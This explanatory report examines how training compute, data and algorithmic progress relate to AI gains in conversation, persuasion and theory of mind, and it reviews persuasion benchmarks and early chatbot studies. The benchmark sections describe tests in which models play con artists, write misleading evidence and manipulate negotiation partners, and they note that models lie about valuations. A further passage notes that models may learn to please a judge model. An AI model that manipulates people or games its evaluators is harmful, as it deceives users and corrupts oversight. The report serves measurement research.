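# How compute, data and algorithms relate to gains in the social skills of AI systems

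## What are compute, data and algorithmic progress, and which skills count as social?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on these models. They write code and answer factual questions, but they also hold conversations, persuade people to change their opinions and work out what a character in a story believes. They do all of this much better than a few years ago. Over the same years, developers used far more computing power for training, gathered more and better text, and changed their training methods. Researchers only partly know how much each change contributed, and the answer may differ from skill to skill.

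### The social skills

Conversation is the broadest of the social skills. It involves keeping track of what the other person has said, giving relevant replies, and noticing and repairing misunderstandings. Persuasion means changing what someone thinks or is willing to do, and it includes negotiation, where each side tries to persuade the other. The third is theory of mind, psychologists' term for working out what people believe, want and feel, and using that to predict what they will do. In a typical test question, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and then Ben moves them to a shelf. The model is asked where Anna will look first, and the correct answer is the drawer, because she doesn't know the keys were moved.

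The three skills overlap, since a persuader has to converse and may do better by guessing what the listener thinks. But a model can improve at one without improving at another, so each needs its own evidence.

Nearly all of that evidence comes from text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, in which the persuasive conversations were written and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Such a test does not cover tone of voice, facial expression, the timing of pauses or relationships that last for months.

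### Training compute

Compute is the amount of arithmetic that a computer performs. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a language model's first and largest stage of training, a simple rule gives a good approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets. D is the number of tokens the model trains on, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for every token, about two when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training procedure works out how to correct the model.

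Llama 3 8B, a model that Meta released for anyone to download, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. The rule gives 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Hackenburg and colleagues list the same total under the heading "effective compute", but the quantity is plain training compute, and "effective compute" has a different meaning below. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or some 700 times as much as Llama 3 8B.

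Totals for commercial models are much less reliable, because their developers rarely publish N or D. For example, the figure that Hackenburg and colleagues use for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate for GPT-4 multiplied by ten, based on what industry insiders said.

Two models can also reach the same total compute with different numbers of parameters and amounts of training text. Qwen1.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used nearly the same compute as Llama 3 8B, with four times the parameters and roughly a quarter of the training text.

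### Data and the stages of training

The formula already includes the amount of data, as D. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, from billions of data points to trillions. The report also puts the stock of high-quality text on the public internet at roughly 10^13 tokens, and the largest training sets are now about that size.

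The formula does not account for the kind of data. Developers remove duplicates, filter out poor pages, adjust the mix of sources and add synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote. Any of these steps can change what a model can do without changing C. Another kind of data is human feedback, where people write example answers or compare two replies and mark the better one.

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the bulk of its text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can reproduce a lot of knowledge but does not yet converse well. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen examples, such as good dialogues. Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers and rewards the better ones. Where no answer key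 exists, developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict how well people will receive a reply, and use its score as the reward. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering. It can go into a long chain of written reasoning before the reply, or into drafting several replies and keeping the best. Hackenburg and colleagues used the second approach in part of their work. At every turn, the model drafted at least 12 replies, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This post-training method also uses extra computation in each conversation, and C includes neither the post-training compute nor that extra computation. The omission matters more than it used to, since Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training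 and inference compute.

### Algorithmic progress

An algorithm here means any part of the method for building a model, such as the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, or the way developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. Algorithmic progress is a change of method that achieves the same performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-5, which scores higher than the earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it.

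Researchers often express algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute. If this year's methods need only a third of the compute that last year's needed for the same performance, the effective compute is three times the actual compute. In practice, the multiplier also includes gains from better data and training techniques. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts these together with algorithms, because researchers who have only a model's compute and test scores cannot distinguish a better algorithm from a cleaner dataset.

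### Steady returns and diminishing returns

Plotted against the logarithm of training compute, performance often falls close to a straight line:

score = a + b log10(C)

The number a sets the height of the line, and b is the gain for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose b is 2 points. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP then adds 2 points and takes 9 × 10^24 extra operations. Going on to 10^26 adds another 2 points but takes ten times as many extra operations. The gain per tenfold increase is constant, but the gain per added FLOP is b/(C ln 10), which shrinks as C grows. Two authors describing the same curve can therefore report steady returns or sharply diminishing ones, depending on which measure they use.

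Hackenburg and colleagues found that a flexible curve did not predict persuasion significantly better than this straight line, which rises by about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute across all their models. On a test with a maximum score, a straight line cannot continue indefinitely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore estimate a single capability number with no ceiling for each of 179 models, based on their results on 38 tests. An S-shaped curve relates this number to the score on each test. The curve is flat where the test is far too hard or far too easy for the model, and roughly straight in between. The capability number rises approximately in line with the logarithm of compute, but this is an observed pattern that may not hold at scales nobody has tried.

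### Putting a new method and a larger model on one scale

Suppose a training method adds 3 points to a model's score. Whether that is a lot depends on how hard 3 points would be to get by other means. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring this difficulty in compute. If the method is applied to a model trained with compute C, and a model without the method would need an estimated compute C′ to match the improved score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

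With a log-linear score the ratio follows directly. The extra compute has to supply the same gain as the method, so b × log10(C′/C) = gain, and therefore:

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(gain ÷ slope per tenfold)

In a hypothetical example, the slope b is 2 points per tenfold increase in training compute, and a new method adds 3 points. The method is then equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^1.5, or about 32. If the slope were 1 point, the same gain would be equivalent to a factor of 1,000, and if it were 3 points, a factor of only 10. The measure is very sensitive to b, so where a skill responds weakly to scale, almost any useful method will look equivalent to an enormous increase in compute.

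A method may help with one task and hardly at all with another, whereas more pre-training tends to help across many tasks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text was worth about 5 times the compute on science and engineering tests but more than 67 times on mathematics. They based their estimates on other researchers' published results and ran no experiments themselves, so they place little confidence in any single figure.

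The gain from an algorithmic change can also depend on the size of the model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models to compare the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lenient standard of prediction quality, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter standard, which takes more compute for either design. The gains from most later refinements to the transformer did not grow with scale in this way. The gains also didn't simply multiply when changes were combined. The separate effects of one set of changes implied a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. The largest of these models had under 30 million parameters, so applying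 the results to commercial models is an extrapolation.

### Why the inputs are hard to separate

A new commercial model usually differs from its predecessor in size, training text and post-training, and its developer discloses little about any of them. If the new model is better at conversation, we cannot tell from comparing the two which change was responsible. Statisticians call causes that change together confounded. Comparing more models does not solve the problem, because compute has grown over the same years that methods have improved.

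One remedy is to hold post-training fixed and vary model size. Hackenburg and colleagues took open base models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and gave them all the same conversational fine-tuning, on 100,000 example dialogues. Differences between those models therefore cannot come from one developer's better post-training, but they can still come from pre-training, because the models belong to two families, Qwen and Llama, which were trained on different text. Ho and colleagues estimate the effect of compute only within families whose models share both algorithms and data, which leaves a very small sample of three Llama families with four models each.

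The other remedy is to keep the model fixed and change one method. Hackenburg and colleagues also did this, running the same Llama models with and without fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues, and with and without a reward model to choose the replies. Any difference in persuasion is then due to the method, at least for that model. They repeated the comparison at 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, which partly tests whether the effect depends on size. Outsiders can seldom run such comparisons on the leading commercial systems, because fine-tuning usually requires access to the parameters, and no outsider can retrain such a system from scratch with one thing changed.

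### How fast the inputs are growing

Of the two growth rates, that of training compute is better measured. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The 90% interval is fairly narrow, from fourfold to sixfold a year.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate, from December 2025, is that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. For the models with the most efficient recipes, rather than the most capable models, they estimated ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. The calculation applies the compute-equivalent gain to a year's worth of new methods, and it has the same weakness. The Llama 3.1 family shows a shallower slope than the two older families, for reasons the researchers could not identify,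 and using that family alone raises the estimate from four- or fivefold a year to about twentyfold.

Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the falling price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, so it measures efficiency in use more than in training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level, and gets 60-fold a year. Anson Ho, the first author of the December 2025 estimate, has since given his own best guess as tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

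If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows about thirtyfold a year, or one and a half tenfold steps. Across the range of efficiency estimates, the growth could be anywhere from 5 to 250 times a year. Ho also suspects that better data, much of it synthetic, accounts for a large part of what these studies count as algorithmic gain, so the sixfold figure cannot be treated as measuring algorithms alone. Applying it to social skills is riskier still, because the researchers say the tests behind it probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and a training method that reduces the compute needed for a mathematics test may do little for conversation.

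## How are social skills measured, and can the scores show a trend?

To relate a social skill to compute, researchers need a score that means the same thing for a 2023 model as for a 2026 model. Such scores are hard to find because a conversation has no answer key. Researchers instead ask people for their opinions or preferences, have another model grade the conversation, or look at its outcome, such as the price two negotiators agreed on. These methods differ in their units and in what can make an old score incomparable with a new one.

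### Experiments on people's opinions

In a randomised persuasion experiment, participants are randomly assigned to talk with the model or to a control group, and then everyone reports how far they agree with a statement. The score is the difference between the two groups' average agreement, in percentage points. It does not depend on any other model, and no model can have memorised the answers, because they are the participants' own opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion this way.

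Results from different years are still hard to compare because studies use different issues, countries, conversation lengths and control groups. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which the results of human studies appeared to depend on the model, the conversation design and the topic. Opinion scales also have an upper limit, so a participant who starts at 95 out of 100 can move up only 5 points. Participants may also change over time, if people who have used chatbots for years react differently from people new to them. Testing the old and new models in the same experiment solves most of these problems, but it is expensive, and for fraud or dangerous misinformation it would often be unethical.

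### Questions with fixed answers

The question about Anna's keys in the previous section belongs to this type. The score is usually the share of correct answers or the distance from a reference answer. The original 2023 version of *EQ-Bench* gave models dialogues written by GPT-4, asked them to rate how strongly each character felt certain emotions, and compared the ratings with reference values. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) objects that this covers only the perception of emotion. A model could rate emotions accurately and still reply badly to someone who feels them.

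Tests with fixed questions can be given to any model in any year, which helps in tracking a trend, but models quickly reach the ceiling. Once most models score near the top, further progress hardly shows. In *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 scored above 89% of people on one emotion test, while OpenAI's older DaVinci scored above only 18%. Six later models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, beat the human average on tests of emotional intelligence, according to the University of Geneva's announcement *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*

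Test items can also end up in the training data, which *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes as a common limitation of automated tests. This is a particular problem for measuring trends, because text that went online in 2023 can be in the training data of later models but not earlier ones, so scores could rise through exposure alone. Prompts also affect results. In the 2023 emotion study, some models could complete the test only with extra prompting, and others scored better with it.

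### Conversations graded by a judge model

A judge model is a language model that grades what other models write. The best-known social skills test that uses one is *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). Two models play characters with private goals. One might want to sell a chair for $90 while the other wants to buy it for $80. They take turns speaking or acting, up to 20 turns in all, and GPT-4 then rates each on seven dimensions. Goal completion, believability and knowledge gained are scored from 0 to 10, the effects on the relationship and on material benefits from −5 to 5, and keeping secrets and following social rules from −10 to 0.

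GPT-4's ratings are a better substitute for human ratings on some dimensions than on others. When models played the characters, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71 for goal completion but only 0.22 for keeping secrets. Where they differed, GPT-4's rating was more often the higher one.

A model's score also depends on its partner. In one episode, GPT-4 failed to find a mutual friend because its partner, Llama 2, repeatedly did not answer its question. Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged each model's results over all partners. GPT-4's average goal score was 7.62, and the weakest of the four models averaged 4.10. If stronger models later replace those partners, a model's average can rise even though the model itself has not changed.

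By 2026, goal scores had moved close to the top of the scale. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) lists 7.47 for the small open model Qwen3-8B, 9.12 for GPT-4o and 9.75 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-4's 7.62 and Astra's 9.75 can't be read as a trend, because the newer study used its own set of 240 tasks. Even within that study, the scale has little room left to separate GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from Astra, which was released in September 2026. On the relationship dimension, GPT-4o scores higher than Astra, at 2.68 to 2.17.

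Harder tasks leave some room for scores to rise. On the 20 hardest tasks in the original study, GPT-4 scored 4.85 when it talked with people, while people scored around 6. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) strings many episodes together, and the goal scores of models with a simple memory fell over time while people kept performing well. But each harder version starts a new series of scores rather than extending the old one. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) also used GPT-4's ratings to train models. After such training, a higher rating may partly mean that the model has learned to produce what the judge rates highly.

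EQ-Bench 3 shares little with the original test except its name. It has 45 role-play scenarios, most of them with the user's messages written in advance over three turns, according to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench*. Fixed messages remove the problem of changing partners, though they also mean that the user never reacts to what the model wrote. EQ-Bench uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 to compare the models' replies in pairs, and turns the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win a comparison with probability

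P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An Elo lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points to winning 91%. Elo has no fixed ceiling, but only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 200 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any predicted win rate. Ratings from two different years are therefore comparable only if some of the same models stay in the pool to fix the scale.

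Changing the judge model can move a score more than years of progress might. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same system scored 59.60 on EQ-Bench 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge and 37.65 with GPT-5.5. *MirrorBench* (2026) used GPT-4o for both roles in a conversation and changed only the judge. One measure of human-likeness ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 and was highest when GPT-4o was also the judge.

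Rankings tend to change less than score levels when the judge changes, but they have biases too. In *GAUGE* (2026), which tested customer-service-style agents, two leading judge models put OpenAI's agents in the top three places for user satisfaction, although one of those agents, GPT-5.4, ranked only seventh to ninth on verified results. A judge can also be very consistent and still wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that a judge repeated its verdict 98% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56% of cases.

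### Human preference ratings

People can judge the models instead. For *EIBench* (2026), annotators played a user in an emotional situation, such as an angry customer, and talked with two anonymous models side by side. They picked the one that handled the situation better. *EIBench* converted 4,416 such comparisons of 15 models into Elo ratings.

The same person sees both models on the same day, so a general rise in users' expectations matters less than it would for scores out of ten. Ratings can still shift if users start to value different things or if the pool of models changes. Length is another problem because raters often prefer longer answers. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) counted a long reply as equal only if it was clearly better, and set the threshold for "long" at 300 words in English. Ratings made with such a rule should not be put in the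 same series as ratings made without one.

Scores also depend on what the raters are asked. AttuneBench, which scores emotional intelligence from human annotations, reports that model rankings change with the metric and advises against relying on the composite score alone.

### Games and negotiations

Games have the advantage that a simple rule can determine the result, which is counted in units such as money, tokens or wins. But a model's score also depends on its opponent. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) split 100 tokens between two models in proportion to how much each claimed to value them. If both claim 50, they get 50 tokens each. If one claims 100 and the other still claims 50, they get about 67 and 33.

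When a model plays this game against a copy of itself, the two payoffs always add up to 100, so the average is 50 however good the model becomes. The researchers used self-play but measured how often the models overstated their valuations by more than 10%, which can change. In a debate game, they instead used a fixed opponent, Claude Opus 4.7, which always argued the true side. Scores against a fixed opponent remain comparable until the tested models beat it nearly every time or the opponent's developer withdraws it.

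### The OECD's scale

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, describes social interaction in five levels in its 2025 AI Capability Indicators. At level 1, a system follows fixed scripts. At level 3, it reads body language, infers what people intend and manages simple group situations. At level 5, it fits into any social environment. The level depends on seven dimensions: embodiment, social memory, identity, communication, affective skills, social perception and social problem solving.

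The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* places both GPT-4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o is there because of its strong social memory, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is much worse at solving social problems. The ratings date from November 2024, and the OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, social interaction is one of the areas with few formal tests, and experts filled the gaps where tests were missing.

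A scale of this kind is ordinal. Level 3 is higher than level 2, but the steps between levels may differ in size, so a slope per tenfold increase in compute would have no clear meaning. The levels are also so coarse that a text-only model could become far more persuasive and stay at level 2 because it has no body. But they refer to human abilities, which change slowly, so the scale should not need replacing every time models improve. It suits a broad check every few years better than an estimate of what compute contributes.

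### Nine persuasion tests on the same fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues checked whether different tests of persuasion rank models in the same order, in which case the choice of test would matter little. They ran nine published automated tests on fifteen models from 2023 to 2026, ranging from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1-mini served as the listener wherever a test needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge.

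| Test | What the model has to do | Score | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Argue for a social or political claim | Change in the listener's stated support | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify preferring one debate argument to another | Wins against a text by GPT-4 | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in stated intention | 0.63 |
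| Rewrite Text | Make a human text more persuasive | Rating by a model trained on human judgements | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a codeword without noticing | Share of games won | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | Judge's rating | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and obtain a donation | Dollars received, out of 100 | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | Share of cases where the listener repeats it | −0.57 |
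| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a debate | Shift of the other two agents towards it | Left out as unreliable |

The researchers first checked each test's internal consistency by splitting its items at random into halves and comparing the results. Eight tests passed the threshold of 0.80. Mislead Debate reached only 0.74, apparently because of a limit on message length. Removing the limit made the test reliable, but the new ranking correlated at just 0.21 with the old one, so changing a seemingly minor technical setting had made it almost a different test.

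Across the eight reliable tests, the average Spearman correlation between two tests' rankings of the models was 0.25. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. With fifteen models, 0.25 means that a model's places in two rankings typically differ by about five, compared with about six for random rankings. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

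Random noise in the scores can hide agreement, and there is a standard correction for it. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives the correlation that perfectly reliable tests would show. For two tests that only just reach 0.80, this is

0.25 ÷ √(0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.31

The researchers' own correction, which uses a cautious estimate of each test's reliability, gives 0.29. Both figures are far below 0.7, the researchers' reference value for two measures of the same thing.

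Most of the agreement that does exist comes from the weaker models. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models that the researchers ran themselves and 0.00 among the five they reached through a provider's service, which include the strongest. The zero is imprecise, since five models are very few and rankings of similar models agree less in any case. Still, these tests separate weak models from strong ones much better than they rank the leading systems.

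### Refusals

Some of the disagreement comes from refusals rather than skill, because the researchers scored a refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. Excluding refusals and empty replies raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. Most of the increase came from Claude Fable 5.1, which refused every game of MakeMeSay, and from the refusals of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B in MakeMePay.

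Indirect refusals are harder to detect. On False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64% of its texts it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When the researchers counted only texts that supported the claim, its success rate was 91%, compared with a median of 63% across the models. The test's average correlation with the other tests then rose from −0.26 to 0.38. The texts a model agrees to write may be the easier ones, so the 91% may somewhat overstate its skill.

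A score that counts unattempted tasks as failures can reverse a trend over time. Suppose an older model attempts every persuasion task and succeeds in 50% of them, while its successor attempts 40% and succeeds in 90% of those. The score falls from 50% to 36%, although the newer model persuades far better when it tries. A drop in attempts caused by stronger safety training would then be mistaken for a loss of social skill.

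### General capability

The other explanation is that some tests mostly measure how capable a model is in general. The researchers gave all fifteen models two ordinary tests, MMLU-Pro for knowledge and reasoning and IFEval for following instructions, and combined the results into one capability score. The last column of the table shows how each test correlates with that score. If the models were ordered at random, the correlation would fall between −0.52 and 0.52 in 95% of cases, so five tests clearly correlate with capability and Benign Request falls just short.

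Of the persuasion tests, Subjective Opinion follows the capability score most closely. Their rankings correlate at 0.90, which is higher than its correlation with any other persuasion test, so a rising score on it may show little that a knowledge test would not. More capable models tend to score lower on False Claim because they decline its task more often.

Controlling for capability lowered the average correlation between the rankings from 0.25 to 0.15. Some pairs changed much more. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to about zero, which suggests that they had agreed only because both follow capability. The correlation between False Claim and Reduce Meat rose from −0.11 to 0.39.

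The five tests of honest persuasion agreed with one another at 0.56, while the three reliable tests of manipulation agreed at 0.03. This division seems sensible, but the researchers tried eighteen groupings, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of attempts. The comparison also depends on a simulated listener, and people may respond differently. When the researchers used a second model as the listener on two of the tests, it gave rankings similar to the original ones, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83.

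### Manipulation in six environments

Zaman and colleagues found even less agreement. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments: the token game, a debate, a village sharing common funds, a sales conversation, a hiring-style committee and an email-sorting task. They set the email task aside for a later check and ranked the models in each of the other five by how often they manipulated when the instructions permitted it. The average correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.055, and the most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in the sales conversation.

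With only six models, any single correlation is very uncertain. The study also mostly measures how readily a model manipulates rather than how well, so it cannot show that the ability to manipulate varies this much from task to task. The setting strongly affected the results. In the debate, the jurors' initial opinions affected the outcome about four times as much as the next most important factor the researchers varied, and in the token game the penalty for lying mattered most. A newer edition of such a test with slightly different claims or penalties could therefore produce a trend that has little to do with the models.

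### What a usable trend measure would need

To measure a trend, researchers have to test old and new models together, with the same items, prompts, partner and judge. An error in the judge then affects both, though perhaps not equally, since judges may score certain styles higher. Researchers can retest old open models because anyone can keep a copy, whereas companies retire their commercial models. At least part of the test should stay unpublished, so that newer models cannot have trained on it.

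When models reach the top of a test's scale and it needs harder items, some models have to take both the old and new versions to connect the two scales. Ho and colleagues linked 38 tests this way into their single capability number. The method assumes that the tests largely measure the same thing, which is not true of persuasion tests that correlate at 0.25. For now, honest argument and the various kinds of manipulation need separate series of scores.

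To show a trend, a scale needs room for scores to rise and steps of known size. Opinion change in percentage points and Elo ratings meet these needs more readily than marks out of ten. Comparing models in pairs may help. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), pairwise judgements predicted performance better than absolute marks, and the choice of method mattered more than the choice of judge. The tasks included science, coding and mathematics, so the result may not carry over to conversation.

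Each score should be reported with the share of tasks the model attempted, its success on those attempts, and its general capability. Some of the results also need checking against people. Of the three tests in the persuasion comparison that used a judge model, only Rationale came with published human verdicts, and GPT-4o agreed with 77% of them. The simulated listeners were not checked against people. A randomised experiment on a few of the same models, old and new, would show whether a gain on the automated test corresponds to any gain in persuading people.

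## Has conversation improved because of scale or because of training method?

Scale and training method have both improved conversation, but in different ways. In studies from 2020 to 2022, larger models usually gave more sensible replies. Fine-tuning and the method of choosing a reply had more effect than size on whether people liked talking to a model and whether it was safe and accurate. Those studies are old, but they report each model's size and training, which developers of commercial models now rarely disclose.

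### Meena

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, described Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Google trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations, with the single aim of predicting the next token of a reply. The usual measure of such predictions is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the actual next token)

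A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The best version of Meena reached 10.2.

Crowd workers then talked with the chatbot and judged whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense after almost any statement, but it isn't specific. The final score is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. A bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time but was never specific, so it scored 35%. People scored 86% and the best version of Meena scored 72%.

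Across the different versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in these scores. This is good evidence that models that predict conversation better also reply better, at least on these two criteria. But the versions differed in their number of layers, length of training and network design, all of which affect perplexity. For example, the largest model with a newer design reached a perplexity of 10.2, while the largest standard transformer reached 10.7 after the same number of training steps. The correlation therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from scale. It also shows little about the effect of data, because every version learned from the same dataset.

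Other gains came from changes in how Meena produced its replies. At each turn, it generated 20 candidate replies and kept the most probable one. This raised its score by about 10 points compared with generating a single reply. With 400 candidates, the replies made less sense than with 20. Adjusting how the model selected words raised the score from 72% to 74%, and adding a rule that discarded replies repeating an earlier turn raised it to 79%. These last two changes closed half of the 14-point gap between Meena and people without further training.

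### BlenderBot

Later in 2020, Facebook's researchers found a case where better prediction did not make a better conversation partner. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) built BlenderBot models with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. They pre-trained them on Reddit discussions and fine-tuned them on four much smaller collections of conversations, chosen to teach personality, knowledge, empathy and a mixture of all three. Raters read two complete conversations side by side and chose the speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long time.

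The 9.4-billion-parameter model had lower perplexity than the 2.7-billion-parameter model (12.2 against 13.3), but raters preferred the smaller model in 56% of comparisons, a lead small enough that it could be due to chance. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used only about 3.5 times as much compute. A tenfold or hundredfold increase might have made a clearer difference. Raters preferred the 2.7-billion-parameter model to the 90-million-parameter model by a similar margin, 57% to 43%, which was not statistically significant either.

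Fine-tuning and reply length had larger effects. The researchers compared several versions with published conversations from Meena:

| Version of BlenderBot | Share of raters who preferred it to Meena |
|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters, pre-training only | 53% |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, no minimum reply length | 50% |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, replies of at least 20 tokens | 75% |
| 9.4 billion, fine-tuned, replies of at least 20 tokens | 67% |
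| 90 million, fine-tuned, replies of at least 20 tokens | 61% |

Requiring replies of at least 20 tokens raised the preference for the same fine-tuned model over Meena from 50% to 75%. With fine-tuning and longer replies, even the smallest BlenderBot beat Meena, which had almost 30 times as many parameters. The comparison with Meena is weaker because Google had published only some of Meena's conversations, and the people in them knew which chatbot they were testing. But these weaknesses affect every row of the table, so they matter less for comparing one BlenderBot with another.

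It is harder to say whether longer replies made the conversations better, since a model that says more may simply seem more interested. Raters who compared the best BlenderBot's conversations with conversations between two people chose the chatbot 49% of the time. Roller and colleagues still thought it was nowhere near as good as a person. The conversations had only about 14 turns, started with "Hi!" and rarely went deeply into any topic. Across 100 of them, the chatbot used the phrase "do you have" 110 times, while people used it 6 times in the same number of messages. Training the model to avoid overused phrases reduced the repetition but did not make raters find it more engaging. Someone who reads only one short conversation can't tell that the chatbot uses the same phrases in others.

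### LaMDA

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gives a better comparison of scale and fine-tuning because the Google researchers trained models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters and tested each with and without fine-tuning.

In the LaMDA study, researchers rated quality by whether replies were sensible, specific and interesting. Quality generally rose with size, and the fine-tuned model did better at every size. Safety hardly improved with size unless the researchers also fine-tuned the model. This makes sense, since a model that gets better at predicting web text also gets better at predicting the offensive parts. The researchers also measured groundedness, which is the share of replies supported by an authoritative source among those that made factual claims. It rose somewhat with size and reached 73.2% in the fine-tuned model, which could look things up.

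The fine-tuning had two parts. In the first, crowd workers labelled thousands of replies, and the model learned to predict their labels. It could then draft several replies, discard those it predicted to be unsafe, and choose the one with the highest value of

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted probability that people would give the reply that label. The model also learned from 800,000 turns of existing dialogue that it had itself selected with these predictions. In the second part, it learned to send queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and to correct its draft using the results.

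Thoppilan and colleagues pre-trained their largest model for 57.7 days on 1,024 chips. Fine-tuning it took 36 hours on 64 chips, or about 0.16% of the pre-training chip time. The fine-tuned model gave sensible replies 92.3% of the time. They estimated that a model without fine-tuning might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to match this. That would be a very large compute-equivalent gain, but they were extrapolating far beyond the three model sizes they had trained.

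In another test, the models played Mount Everest and answered questions about it. Their only preparation for the role was an opening greeting. Crowd workers found 65% of the fine-tuned model's messages helpful, compared with 18% for the model without fine-tuning. The difference in staying in character was much smaller, at 91% for the fine-tuned model and 85% for the other. The model could already play a part after pre-training, but fine-tuning made it much more helpful.

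The LaMDA results still do not isolate the effect of the number of parameters. The largest model trained on roughly 770 billion tokens and the smaller two on about 130 billion each, judging by their training steps and batch size. Training compute therefore rose about 400-fold from the smallest model to the largest because both parameters and text increased. Fine-tuning likewise combined new data, a new way of choosing replies and access to outside information. The researchers tested its two parts separately on the largest model, and groundedness rose with each. But a search system can supply facts that the model never learned, so its contribution should not count as an improvement in the model's own conversational skill.

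### InstructGPT

The best-known evidence that training method matters comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters on contractors' example answers. They then trained the models, which they called InstructGPT, by reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the contractors' rankings of answers.

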